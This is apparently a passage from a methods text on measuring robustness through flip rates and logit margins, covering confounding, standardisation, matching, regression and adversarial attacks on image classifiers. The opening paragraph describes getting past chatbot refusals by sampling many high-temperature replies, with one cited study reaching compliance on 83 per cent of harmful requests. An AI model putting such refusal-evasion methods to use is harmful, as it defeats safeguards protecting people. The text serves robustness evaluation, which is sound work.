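For a claim about a deployed product, such as "our chatbot resists jailbreaks", the overall flip rate is the right quantity, provided that the test resembles actual use in the number of attempts as much as in the choice of requests. If a chatbot refuses a request in 99 per cent of sampled replies, refusal leads compliance by 4.6 logits, and the chatbot will usually look safe in a test with one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that someone who samples 392 replies would have a 98 per cent chance of getting at least one that complies. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 replies per request, at a high temperature to make them more varied, and at least one reply succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests.

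To test the claim that a training method makes models more robust, researchers can train copies of one model by two methods and test them on the same items. In that case, the margin is one of the things the training changes, so it is not a confounder, and the difference in overall flip rates is the effect of the method as measured by that test. Margins and displacements can then show how the method works. If the researchers instead compare two finished products, differences in size or training data may confound the comparison. Matching the products on margin would not fix this, because those differences also affect displacement and the matching would remove part of the training's effect.

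Researchers often test whether a component causes a behaviour by overwriting or deleting that part of the network. If they test every component on the same prompts, the starting margins are identical and cannot confound the comparison, but they can if one component is tested on easy prompts and another on hard ones. Even with identical prompts, the flip rate is a crude measure of a component's effect. Deleting a component that supplies 3 logits of a 5-logit lead flips nothing, while deleting one that supplies 0.2 logits flips an answer that led by 0.1. It therefore helps to report the size of the change as well, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does by measuring the correct label's logit, the margin and the flip rate separately.

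### The problem with testing only correct answers

Testers often keep only the questions that a model answered correctly before the perturbation, so that they don't mistake a lack of knowledge for fragility. But some correct answers are lucky guesses, and a weaker model has more of them.

Two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions with four options. The stronger model knows 80 answers and guesses the other 20, getting 5 right. The weaker model knows 40 and guesses 60, getting 15 right. Rewording flips 2 per cent of known answers and 40 per cent of guesses in both models. Among correct answers, the stronger model's flip rate is 3.6 out of 85, or 4.2 per cent, and the weaker model's is 6.8 out of 55, or 12.4 per cent. The weaker model looks about three times as sensitive to wording, even though the flip rates for known answers and for guesses are the same in both models. Across all 100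 questions, the rates would be 9.6 and 24.8 per cent, so counting only correct answers also lowers the weaker model's rate by more percentage points.

Correctness is a collider because knowledge and luck both produce it. Training affects it too, so researchers who compare two training methods on each model's own correct answers are using a different set of questions for each model, and those sets depend partly on the training. Using only questions that both models got right makes the questions the same but not the margins, and it leaves out the questions that only the better model could answer.

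Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derived an exact formula for the distortion. Let $A$ be 1 if the model passes the test on an item and 0 if not, and let $C$ be 1 if its original answer was correct and 0 if not. The pass rate among correct items is $E[AC]/E[C]$, where $E$ means the average over all items. Subtracting the overall pass rate, $E[A]$, gives

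$$\Delta = \frac{E[AC] - E[A]E[C]}{E[C]} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}$$

The numerator is the covariance of passing and being correct, which is positive when the two tend to occur together. The gap is zero if passing and correctness are uncorrelated, or if the model gets everything right. The formula also works for flips.

In their own test of reasoning, they gave models arithmetic problems, changed an intermediate value in each one and checked whether the new answer was right. The language model GLM-5.3 passed on 50.7 per cent of 1,000 problems, but on 58.1 per cent of those it had originally solved. Three other models also did better on problems they had originally solved, by 1.6 to 6.0 points, although two of these gaps were too small to distinguish from chance. Differences in the number of operations that the testers could change, a rough measure of difficulty, accounted for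 43 per cent of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest is unexplained.

Pan and Pan recommend scoring every item wherever the test allows it. Tests that count flips usually do, since wrong answers can change as well as right ones. But the overall flip rate does not show how much harm the flips do. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) describes two models that both changed about 19.5 per cent of their answers. One lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8, because it changed more correct answers. Reporting flips from right and from wrong answers separately, alongside the total, shows both how often answers change and how often correct answers are lost.

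### Is a large margin simply robustness?

There is a serious objection to adjusting for the margin at all:

1. An output is robust if it survives perturbation.
2. An output cannot flip if its margin is more than √2 times the displacement.
3. So, if displacement stays the same, enlarging the margins makes outputs more robust.
4. A comparison at equal margins therefore removes some of the robustness that the test was supposed to measure.

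For small, bounded perturbations, the margin is part of what should be measured. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compares a small language model's token choices when it processes the same text alone and in a batch of 32, which slightly changes the rounding errors. Of 32,640 token choices, 62 flipped, all among the 4.3 per cent with margins below 0.05 logits. Running the texts alone a second time flipped none. A margin above 0.05 was therefore enough to prevent a flip under this perturbation, and training that enlarged the smallest margins would really fix the problem.

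Robustness gained through a larger margin is no worse than robustness gained in other ways. Under the Gaussian noise model, doubling every margin has exactly the same effect on flips as halving the noise. The larger margin also exists before any perturbation is applied, so it could help against many kinds.

The argument's weak point is premise 3's condition that displacement stays the same. Premise 1 doesn't specify a perturbation, but a test covers only some perturbations, and others can cause much larger displacement. In Kalita and Singh's tests on a set of retinal scans, mild noise flipped 21.9 per cent of predictions and JPEG compression flipped 2.3 per cent. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression flipped more than three times as many predictions as noise did. Within each dataset the starting margins were the same for both perturbations, so the margins cannot explain these differences.

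A deliberate attack can overcome the margin. When Kalita and Singh let an attacker change each pixel value by up to 3 per cent of its range, the attack nearly always succeeded on the four networks in one experiment. In another experiment, with 14 networks, they randomly paired attacked images with unattacked ones, and the attacked image had the higher top probability in about 98 per cent of pairs. After the attack, the networks were very confident in the wrong label, so a margin measured then would have made the error look like a secure answer.

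A flip rate measures robustness to the perturbations in the test, whether that robustness comes from larger margins or smaller displacements. A claim about stronger or different perturbations requires measuring displacement under those too. For example, training could double refusal margins and leave displacement under rewording unchanged, but double displacement under a jailbreak. The refusals would then be no harder to break with that jailbreak than before.

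## How can a study match or stratify on margin?

The most direct way to compare flip rates at equal margins is to sort the test items into bands by margin. For example, testers might give two new hypothetical models, A and B, 1,000 reworded questions each. They measure every margin before rewording the questions, and call it low if it is under 1 logit and high otherwise.

| Margin band | Model A | Model B |
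|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 flips in 100 items (30%) | 150 flips in 600 items (25%) |
| High | 18 flips in 900 items (2%) | 4 flips in 400 items (1%) |
| All items | 48 flips in 1,000 items (4.8%) | 154 flips in 1,000 items (15.4%) |

B flips less often than A in both bands, but B's overall rate is three times A's because 600 of B's items had low margins, compared with only 100 of A's. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, trace it to an overlooked confounder that is more common in one group than in the other.

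### Standardising to a common mix

Standardisation applies Pearl's adjustment formula to the bands. The testers multiply each band's flip rate by its share of a chosen standard mix, then add the results, using the same mix for both models. The two models together have 700 low-margin items out of 2,000, so the pooled mix is 35 per cent low and 65 per cent high.

- Model A: 0.35 × 30% + 0.65 × 2% = 11.8%
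- Model B: 0.35 × 25% + 0.65 × 1% = 9.4%

B's flip rate now comes out 2.4 points lower. These are the rates the models would show on items with the pooled mix of margins, provided that items in the same band don't differ between the models in some other way that affects flips.

Using a different mix changes what the adjusted rate estimates, as Kenah (2024) explains for medical studies in *Rothman diagrams*. With A's mix, A's rate stays at 4.8 per cent and B's becomes 3.4 per cent, an estimate of how often B would flip if its items had A's margins. With B's mix, the rates are 18.8 per cent for A and 15.4 per cent for B. B has the lower rate on every mix because it flips less often in both bands. But if B flipped on 3 per cent of high-margin items instead of 1 per cent, it would have the lower rate only on mixes with more than a sixth of their items in the low band. In that case, the band rates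 are more informative than any single adjusted figure.

Kenah gives the example of a study of 1,314 women in Newcastle, in which 23.9 per cent of smokers and 31.4 per cent of non-smokers died within 20 years. The smokers were younger on the whole. After standardisation to the age distribution of all the women, the figures were 30.6 per cent for smokers and 25.6 per cent for non-smokers.

Age is a safe variable to adjust for there, because smoking doesn't change anyone's age. But you can't tell from the numbers alone whether an adjustment is safe. *Causal inference*, a review of a textbook, describes a table in which patients on a drug survive less often than other patients overall, but more often within each subgroup. If the subgroups are men and women, the subgroup results are right. But if patients are grouped by whether their blood pressure is high or low after treatment, the overall result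 is right, because the drug can lower blood pressure. Whether to standardise on the margin likewise depends on whether it is a confounder or a mediator.

### Matching within a tolerance

A band treats a margin of 0.1 logits the same as one of 0.9. Matching controls for margin more finely by pairing each item from one model with an item from the other whose margin differs by no more than a set tolerance, or caliper, such as 0.1 logits. The testers drop items without a partner and compare flip rates among the rest.

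Dropping unmatched items changes what the study estimates. Even if the testers paired items only by band, they could form at most 500 pairs, because A has only 100 low-margin items and B has only 400 high-margin ones. With the same flip rates in each band, A would flip on 38 of its 500 items (7.6 per cent) and B on 29 (5.8 per cent). Half of the test results would go unused, and the estimate would apply to a mix with 20 per cent low-margin items, which neither model had.

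Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, advises researchers to choose the pairs without using the outcomes, so that they can't try different tolerances until they get the result they want. They then check whether the matched groups are alike. Stuart cites a guideline that the group averages should differ by less than a quarter of a standard deviation and the ratio of the variances should lie between 0.5 and 2. A significance test is a poor check, because discarding items at random also makes a difference less significant.

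Similar averages are not enough for margins, though. Testers should also compare the number of items near zero, which drives the flip rate.

Matching on margin can also pair an algebra problem with a history question. If subject or answer length affects how far a rewording moves the logits, testers can first require an exact match on those and then apply the margin tolerance within each group. Stuart also recommends regression on the matched items to adjust for small remaining differences.

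### Regression on the margin

Logistic regression uses every item and needs no bands. It models the logarithm of the odds of a flip, where the odds are the probability of a flip divided by the probability of no flip:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{flip})}{1-P(\text{flip})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 B + \beta_2 m + \beta_3 (B \times m)$$

$B$ is 1 for Model B and 0 for Model A, and $m$ is the margin. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the change in A's log-odds for each extra logit of margin, and $\beta_1$ is the difference between the models at a margin of zero. The interaction term, $\beta_3$, lets that difference grow or shrink as the margin rises. Without it, the regression would have the same difference in log-odds at every margin.

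The testers convert the coefficients back into flip rates by predicting each item's flip probability twice, once as if it belonged to A and once as if to B, and averaging each set of predictions. If a high-band marker replaces $m$ in the example above, the equation reproduces the four band rates exactly, and the averages are again 11.8 and 9.4 per cent.

Interactions with margin are easy to misread because their direction can depend on the scale. B's flip rate is 5 percentage points lower than A's in the low-margin band and 1 point lower in the high-margin band, so B's advantage shrinks with margin in percentage points. But B's odds of a flip are 0.78 times A's in the low band and 0.49 times A's in the high band, so the advantage grows with margin on the odds scale.

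Odds ratios can also change after adjustment even without confounding. Suppose two models each have half their items at low margin and half at high margin. One flips on 50 per cent of low-margin items and 10 per cent of high-margin items, and the other flips on 75 and 25 per cent. The odds ratio is 3 in each margin band but 2.3 overall. Differences in percentage points don't have this problem, so they better show how much an adjustment changed the result.

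The equation also assumes that the log-odds fall in a straight line as the margin rises. Under the Gaussian noise model, they fall faster at larger margins, dropping by 1.7 as the margin goes from zero to one multiple of the noise spread and by 2.8 as it goes from two multiples to three. Schuster, Rijnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Misspecification of confounder-exposure and confounder-outcome associations leads to bias in effect estimates*, used simulations to show that fitting a straight line to a curved relationship biases the comparison. They suggest splines, which fit a separate line or curve to each range of the variable and join them up.

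### Several perturbations of the same item

Testers who want to compare perturbations, not models, can often avoid measuring the margin altogether. If they apply a formal and a casual rewording to the same question, the starting margin is the same for both, and so are the question's difficulty, topic and length. Conditional logistic regression makes use of this by giving every item its own intercept, as in the formula in *Random forests for the analysis of matched case–control studies*. For item *i* and rewording *j*,

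$$\log\frac{P(\text{flip}_{ij})}{1-P(\text{flip}_{ij})} = \alpha_i + \beta x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 for a formal rewording and 0 for a casual one. The intercept $\alpha_i$ absorbs everything constant about the item. If exactly one of the two rewordings flipped the answer, the probability that it was the formal one is

$$\frac{e^{\alpha_i+\beta}}{e^{\alpha_i+\beta}+e^{\alpha_i}} = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+1}$$

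The intercept has cancelled, so we don't need to know the item's margin. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, 20 answers flip only under the formal rewording, 10 only under the casual one, 30 under both and 140 under neither. The estimated odds ratio for formal versus casual is 20/10, or 2. If the two styles were equally disruptive, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 10 per cent of the time.

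Hu and colleagues gave one model six rewordings of each of 399 questions it had answered correctly. Only 92 questions had a mixture of failures and successes, and the method can't use the others. Among those 92, the rewordings that moved the model's internal state further were more likely to cause an error. The result applies to questions where some rewordings flip the answer and others don't, which leaves out the most secure answers.

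Medical researchers use the same idea when they compare the same patient's health in two different periods. *Core Concepts* explains that this removes stable confounders but not those that change over time. Similarly, comparing rewordings doesn't remove confounders that vary with style, such as length. The medical versions generally require the exposure to be temporary. Tests on a model meet this condition if each rewording starts a fresh conversation, but not if the tester sends them one after another in the same chat.

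The method can't compare two models, because they can have different margins on the same question.

### Does a score add anything to the margin?

Some researchers propose measuring how far to trust an answer with a new score, such as the number of mild perturbations that leave it unchanged. If the score mostly tracks the margin, it requires extra computation but adds little information. To check this, they can fit one regression with the margin alone and another with both the margin and the score, then compare the two on held-out items.

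For image classifiers, Kalita and Singh first worked out when a perturbation-based score could help. The number of perturbations that leave an image's label unchanged depends only on its original logits and on how the perturbations move them (the displacements). So if correctly and wrongly classified images with the same logits move in the same way, the count can't tell them apart. They then sorted the images in each of 84 runs into ten bands by margin, and checked whether the displacement separated right from wrong predictions within a band. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely better than chance. Adding the displacement and the count to a regression on the margin raised the AUROC by only 0.003.

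Those figures concern mistakes in the original predictions. Displacement matters far more for predicting flips, but using it can make the analysis circular. A flip occurs when displacement exceeds the margin, so a regression that included both from the same perturbed run would predict flips perfectly, and we would learn nothing from it. A useful score has to come from something other than the final outcome, such as earlier layers of the network or different perturbations.

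Researchers often test the improvement twice, once through the score's coefficient and once by comparing AUROCs. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* argues that both address the same hypothesis and that the AUROC comparison has serious validity problems when one regression contains the other. It recommends a single test based on the regression, such as the likelihood ratio test. The change in AUROC on new items can then describe the size of the improvement.

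An improvement on one dataset may not carry over to another. Hu and colleagues fitted a score combining margin, displacement and its growth between two layers to questions from the MMLU exam. When they applied the score to ReClor, a set of logical reading questions, its AUROC for one model was 0.926, compared with 0.956 for the margin alone. There were only 15 failures among 604 rewordings, so neither number is precise.

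### Thin overlap and wide bands

In the opening example, B's advantage could be due to chance. If the items are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the standardised difference runs from 1.1 points in A's favour to 5.9 points in B's. About four fifths of the variance comes from A's 100 low-margin items, which make up a tenth of A's test but get 35 per cent of the weight. The data show that A's lead in the overall rates came from its larger margins, but not that B is more stable at equal margins.

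If A had no low-margin items, the testers could compare the models only on high-margin ones. A regression would still give an estimate for the low band by extending A's curve into a range where A has no data. Stuart warns that the usual regression diagnostics don't check for this gap, which a count of items per band would show.

Wide bands cause a different error, because the models' margins can still differ within a band. Under the Gaussian noise model with a spread of 1 logit, a margin of 0.52 gives a flip rate of 30 per cent and a margin of 0.67 gives 25 per cent. If A's low-margin items all had margins of 0.52 and B's all had margins of 0.67, the two models would be equally stable at any given margin, and the 5-point gap in the low band would be due entirely to the remaining difference in margin.

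Sources disagree on how many bands are enough. Stuart cites a classic result that five bands remove at least 90 per cent of the bias from a single continuous variable. *Categorisation of built environment characteristics* cites another study, which found that five or fewer categories tended to leave some confounding, while an ordinary linear term usually controlled for it. Both findings can be true, because removing 90 per cent of the bias still leaves up to a tenth of it, which can matter. Standardising moved the comparison between A and B by 13 points, from 10.6 in A's favour to 2.4 in B's. A tenth of that is 1.3 points, more than half of B's apparent advantage. With enough data, testers can use ten or twenty bands and make them narrowest near zero, where nearly all the flips occur.

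The top band also needs care when the margin is estimated from repeated answers. Guo and colleagues grouped together the questions on which every sampled answer agreed, and models usually gave way to the user less often on these than on the rest. But even 100 identical answers are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a margin of only 3.5 logits, so models can still have very different margins within the top band.

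### Noisy margins

If the margin is measured with error, some confounding remains however narrow the bands are. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced their correlation from 0.49 to −0.02. But the correlation was still 0.33 after controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, in which only 40 per cent of the variance reflected the real temperature. This false link was statistically significant in 92 per cent of 10,000 repetitions.

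More data makes this worse, because the left-over confounding is more likely to reach statistical significance in a larger sample. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 300 cases and measurements of 80 per cent reliability, a worthless predictor appeared to add something 9 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. In another, with 30,000 cases and weaker correlations, the figure was 25 per cent. A large benchmark could therefore seem to show that a stability score adds information beyond the margin when the score is only a second noisy measurement of the margin. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* shows that the bias can also hide a difference rather than exaggerate it.

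Margins estimated from repeated answers are especially prone to this. If a model gives one of two answers with probability 0.9, the true margin is 2.2 logits. An estimate from 21 draws has a standard error of about 0.7 logits. About one time in nine, all 21 draws agree, so there is no finite estimate. With 100 draws, the standard error falls to about 0.3 logits. Testers can measure the noise by splitting the draws in half and comparing the two estimates. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which account for measurement error explicitly.

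### Margins that measure the wrong thing

Two models' logits may be on different scales, as the doubling example showed, so equal margins may not mean the same thing in both. One remedy is to calibrate each model with a temperature fitted on separate, unperturbed data, then recompute the margins. But if training really enlarged the margins, rescaling could remove some of that benefit too. Reporting the comparison with and without rescaling shows whether the conclusion depends on it.

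Dividing each margin by the displacement gives the ratio that governs flips, but matching on that ratio removes the effect under study along with the scale. Suppose training halves the spread of the noise from 1 logit to 0.5. At a margin of 1 logit, the flip rate falls from 15.9 to 2.3 per cent. Matching on the ratio would pair the untrained model's items at 1 logit with the trained model's items at 0.5. Both groups would have a flip rate of 15.9 per cent, so training would appear to have no effect. Training affects the displacement, so adjusting for it breaks Pearl's rule against adjusting for variables that the treatment affects. Stuart gives the same advice for matching.

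In a long answer, the decision may come after the first token. A chatbot might begin both "I can help" and "I can't help" with "I". If "I" leads "Sure" by 6 logits, the first-token margin looks safe, although "can't" may lead "can" by only 0.3. The difference in log-probability between two complete replies accounts for the later tokens, but Guo and colleagues caution that a reply's length and syntax can skew such scores. Sampling whole replies and grouping them by decision avoids that problem but introduces the sampling noise described above. If a model reasons at length before answering, the margin on the final letter mostly reflects how clearly the written reasoning settled the question. That margin can be huge even if the model would reach a different answer on the next run.

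### What to publish

At a minimum, a report can include a table like the one at the start of this section, with the number of items and flips in each margin band for each model. Readers can then use the counts to standardise flip rates to any mix of margins and see which bands have few items from one or more models. Ten bands are much more useful than two, and the testers should state whether they fixed the band edges before they saw the flips.

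Matching, regression and within-item comparison need a file with one row for each combination of item, model and perturbation. It should contain:

- an item number shared by all models and perturbations, and the item's source or subject
- the margin before the perturbation, its unit, the rival output, and the token or answer it refers to
- the number of draws, if the margin comes from sampling
- the output before and after, and whether each was correct
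- the displacement, in a separate column from the margin
- any item that the testers excluded, with the reason

The file should also include the unperturbed results of every comparison model. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ordinary fine-tuning reduced flips by 22 per cent without any term to enlarge margins. If the researchers had compared their new method only with the original model, they would have credited that reduction to the new method.

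Shared item numbers also let readers calculate the uncertainty properly. Tokens from one text, or six rewordings of one question, are not independent, so the same study resampled whole texts or questions to get its confidence intervals. It also compared training methods item by item, after an earlier analysis had treated the results as independent and overstated the confidence. Kalita and Singh's data had more levels, so they resampled combinations of model and dataset, then random seeds, then images. None of these calculations uses the wording of the items, so testers who can't release their jailbreak prompts can still release everything a reader needs to redo the adjustment.

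## How much of adversarial robustness in image classifiers does the margin explain?

In most image classifiers trained to resist attacks, the logit margin is a good guide to which images an attack can get misclassified, but a poor guide to which of two classifiers is more robust. An attack succeeds by moving an image across the decision boundary, where two labels tie for the top score, so its success depends on the distance to that boundary. The same logit margin can correspond to a long distance in one classifier and a short one in another.

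### Distance to the decision boundary

An image's distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest change that gives it a different label. (Many papers call this distance the input margin. Here, "margin" always means the logit margin.) For a classifier with two labels whose margin is a linear function of the pixels, $w \cdot x + b$, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give the distance as

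$$\text{distance} = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. If $w$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, so an image with a margin of 10 is at distance 2. Doubling every logit doubles both the margin and the length, and the image stays at distance 2.

A similar limit applies to deep networks, even though they are not linear. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the margin can fall as the image changes. The margin $m$ can't reach zero until the image has moved by at least $m/L$. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) traces this link to work by Tsuzuku and colleagues, and *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) gives a version that uses the rate near the image. Training can therefore make a classifier more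 robust by raising $m$ or lowering $L$, but the margin reflects only the first change.

No practical method computes the exact distance for a large network. Researchers usually attack the image and record the smallest change that worked, which can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it.

### Margin consistency

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a classifier margin-consistent if margin and distance put every pair of images in the same order. They proved that this is exactly the condition under which a cut-off on the margin can separate vulnerable images from safe ones perfectly, whatever size of attack the tester chooses. The proof has two halves:

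1. Suppose the classifier is margin-consistent. Take all the images within reach of the attack, find the one furthest from the boundary, and use its margin as the cut-off. Every image at that distance or less has a margin at or below the cut-off, and every image further away has a larger margin.
2. Suppose instead that image A is further from the boundary than image B but has a margin no larger than B's. An attack just strong enough to reach B will not reach A. But any margin cut-off that includes B also includes A, so no cut-off works.

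They then tested 32 classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on attacked images. Nineteen classified CIFAR-10 images and 13 classified CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. For each classifier, they estimated the distances of 10,000 test images, measuring a change by the largest shift in any pixel value. In 30 of the 32 classifiers, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between distance and margin was 0.68 to 0.85, which means that distance and margin ranked about 84 to 93 per cent of image pairs in the same order.

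In those 30 classifiers, the margin separated vulnerable images from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 when the attack could shift each pixel value by 3 per cent of its range. A cut-off that flagged 95 per cent of the vulnerable images also flagged 12 to 33 per cent of the safe ones. The correlations were similar, at 0.63 to 0.78, for five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.

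In the two exceptions, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.43, and the AUROCs were 0.67 and 0.83. Both classifiers were trained with methods that deliberately enlarge the distance to the boundary, which may have changed distances without changing margins to match. One of them was among the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers in the study, so low robustness doesn't explain the exceptions. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network that used the activations just before the logits to predict distance to the boundary, the correlations rose to 0.57 and 0.62, so those activations contained some of the information the margins lacked.

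Margins can rank images well by vulnerability within each classifier without being comparable between classifiers. The cut-off that caught 95 per cent of vulnerable images was 11.0 logits in one CIFAR-10 classifier and 1.2 in another with the same architecture. Despite its smaller cut-off, the second was more robust, keeping the correct label under attack on 51 per cent of images, compared with 37 per cent for the first. An image with a margin of 5 logits would probably be vulnerable in the first classifier and safe in the second, so matching images across the two on raw margin would compare images at very different distances from the decision boundary.

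These results also provide little evidence about classifiers without adversarial training. An attack can change such a classifier's prediction on almost any image, so there are hardly any safe images to pick out. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies the idea to images of tumour tissue, notes the same restriction.

### Gradient masking: when a large margin breaks the attack

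A large margin can make a classifier look robust by disabling the attack, without moving the decision boundary further from the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, changes the image in small steps while keeping the total change within a set limit. Each step goes in the direction that most increases the loss $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. PGD finds this direction from the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to each pixel. The loss responds to an incorrect label's logit in proportion to that label's probability, and to the correct label's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$.

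If the correct label leads by 110 logits, the runner-up's probability is about $e^{-110}$, or 10⁻⁴⁸. Standard 32-bit numbers can't represent anything that small, so the computer stores zero. The gradient is then zero at every pixel, and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing every logit by 100 cuts the lead to 1.1 and restores the gradient without changing any label.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reported that, with the original logits of a published CIFAR-10 classifier, nearly all the gradients were zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the estimate of robustness much more accurate. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) multiplied a classifier's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. This markedly changed the classifier's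 measured accuracy under PGD but not its decisions on ordinary images.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examined a published defence that gives some training images more weight than others. It found a form of masking that was hard to detect unless the attacker rescaled the logits.

Gradient masking can create a false link between margin and robustness. The attack can fail on the images with the largest margins even if they aren't robust, so a regression would overstate the margin's effect. Testers can check for this by dividing all the logits by a constant and repeating the attack, using several different constants. Rescaling doesn't change the classifier's true robustness, so any change in the measured robustness comes from the attack. Ngnawé and colleagues avoided this problem by using an attack that follows differences between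 logits instead of the loss. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that rescaling the logits doesn't change that attack's result.

### Certified radii are functions of class probabilities

Randomised smoothing gives a guaranteed minimum distance without running an attack. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, lets an ordinary classifier label each noisy copy, and outputs the most common label. If $p_A$ is the probability of that label, $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, Cohen and colleagues proved that no change smaller than

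$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's output. $R$ is the certified radius, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses the $\Phi$ of the Gaussian noise model, turning a probability back into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

With two labels, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the formula reduces to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The proof uses the ordinary classifier that is easiest to attack among those that give the observed $p_A$. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attack, at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the image. An attack smaller than this distance leaves more than half of the noisy copies on the original side, so the most common label stays the same. The same holds for every other classifier with this $p_A$, since none is easier to attack.

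At a fixed noise level, the class probabilities determine the certified radius, so two images with the same probabilities get the same radius. Comparing two classifiers at equal class probabilities would therefore never show a difference in radius, however much one had improved on the other.

These probabilities are the fractions of noisy copies of the image that receive each label, not the softmax probabilities of the clean image, so inflating the logits doesn't affect them. They are still closely related to the margin. In the Gaussian noise model, an output with margin $m$ and noise spread $s$ survives with probability $\Phi(m/s)$, which would make the certified radius $\sigma m/s$. For the linear classifier, $s = \sigma\lVert w \rVert$, so the radius is $m/\lVert w \rVert$, which is exactly the distance to the boundary.

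The certified radius also depends on the runner-up label's probability. Certification often uses the two-label formula even when there are more labels, which assumes that the runner-up has all the remaining probability. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this can discard valid guarantees. If the top label has a probability of 0.45 and the runner-up 0.20, the full formula gives a radius of 0.36σ, while the two-label formula gives no guarantee.

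Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that averaging the radii over a test set gives a misleading comparison between classifiers. With σ = 1, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to an image's radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. In a standard test with 100,000 noisy copies per image, a classifier that is always right under noise on half the images and always wrong on the rest would average 1.9, while one that is right 90 per cent of the time on every image would average about 1.3.

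To show that this matters in practice, Sun and colleagues dropped the hard images partway through training and concentrated on the easy ones. Compared with plain training on noisy images, this raised the average radius on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 from 0.56 to 0.76. The share of images that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly without an attack fell from 68.7 to 59.3 per cent, while the share certified at a radius of 1.75 rose from 4.8 to 23.0 per cent. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of $p_A$ instead of the average radius. The distribution shows whether an improvement came from easy or hard images, as does a table of flip rates by margin band.

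### Does stability under mild changes add anything to confidence?

Kalita and Singh made six mild changes to each image: a rotation of 2 degrees, 10 per cent more brightness, 10 per cent more contrast, slight noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. They counted unchanged labels and also computed a consistency score, which is the average of two numbers: the share of the six versions that kept the original label, and 1 minus the average change in top probability. If five of the six versions kept the label and the top probability moved by 0.06 on average, the score would be (0.83 + 0.94)/2, or 0.89.

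Across 201 evaluations, they compared this score with measures that need only the original image. The figures below are AUROCs for separating correct from wrong predictions.

| Classifiers | Evaluations | Top probability | Margin | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, only the last layer retrained | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 |
| Vision transformers, only the last layer retrained | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
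| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen varied architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 |
| Ensembles of five last layers | 36 | 0.851 | not reported | 0.786 |

The consistency score did worse than top probability in every group. In the first group, it was worse by 0.057 (95 per cent interval 0.043 to 0.073). It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

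Their redundancy condition puts in exact terms the earlier argument that stability can't help if correct and wrong predictions move alike. Let $z$ be the logits of the original image, $\Delta$ the changes in the logits under the six perturbations, and $C$ the consistency score, which is computed entirely from $z$ and $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is unrelated to whether the prediction is correct among images with the same $z$, then

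$$P(\text{correct} \mid z, C) = P(\text{correct} \mid z)$$

and no score that uses $C$ can beat the best score based on $z$ alone.

The condition roughly held for ordinary images. Within bands of similar margin, displacement separated correct from wrong predictions with the AUROC of 0.515 mentioned above, and it beat chance in only 37 of 84 evaluations. This is strong evidence for the condition but doesn't fully test it, because the condition requires all the logits to be equal, not only the margin.

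The correlation between the margin and the share of versions that kept the label averaged 0.55, but it fell to 0.07 after Kalita and Singh controlled for top probability. Top probability and margin measure nearly the same thing, so controlling for one removes most of the variation in the other. The drop therefore shows that the link between margin and stability is almost entirely a link between top probability and stability, not that margin has little to do with stability.

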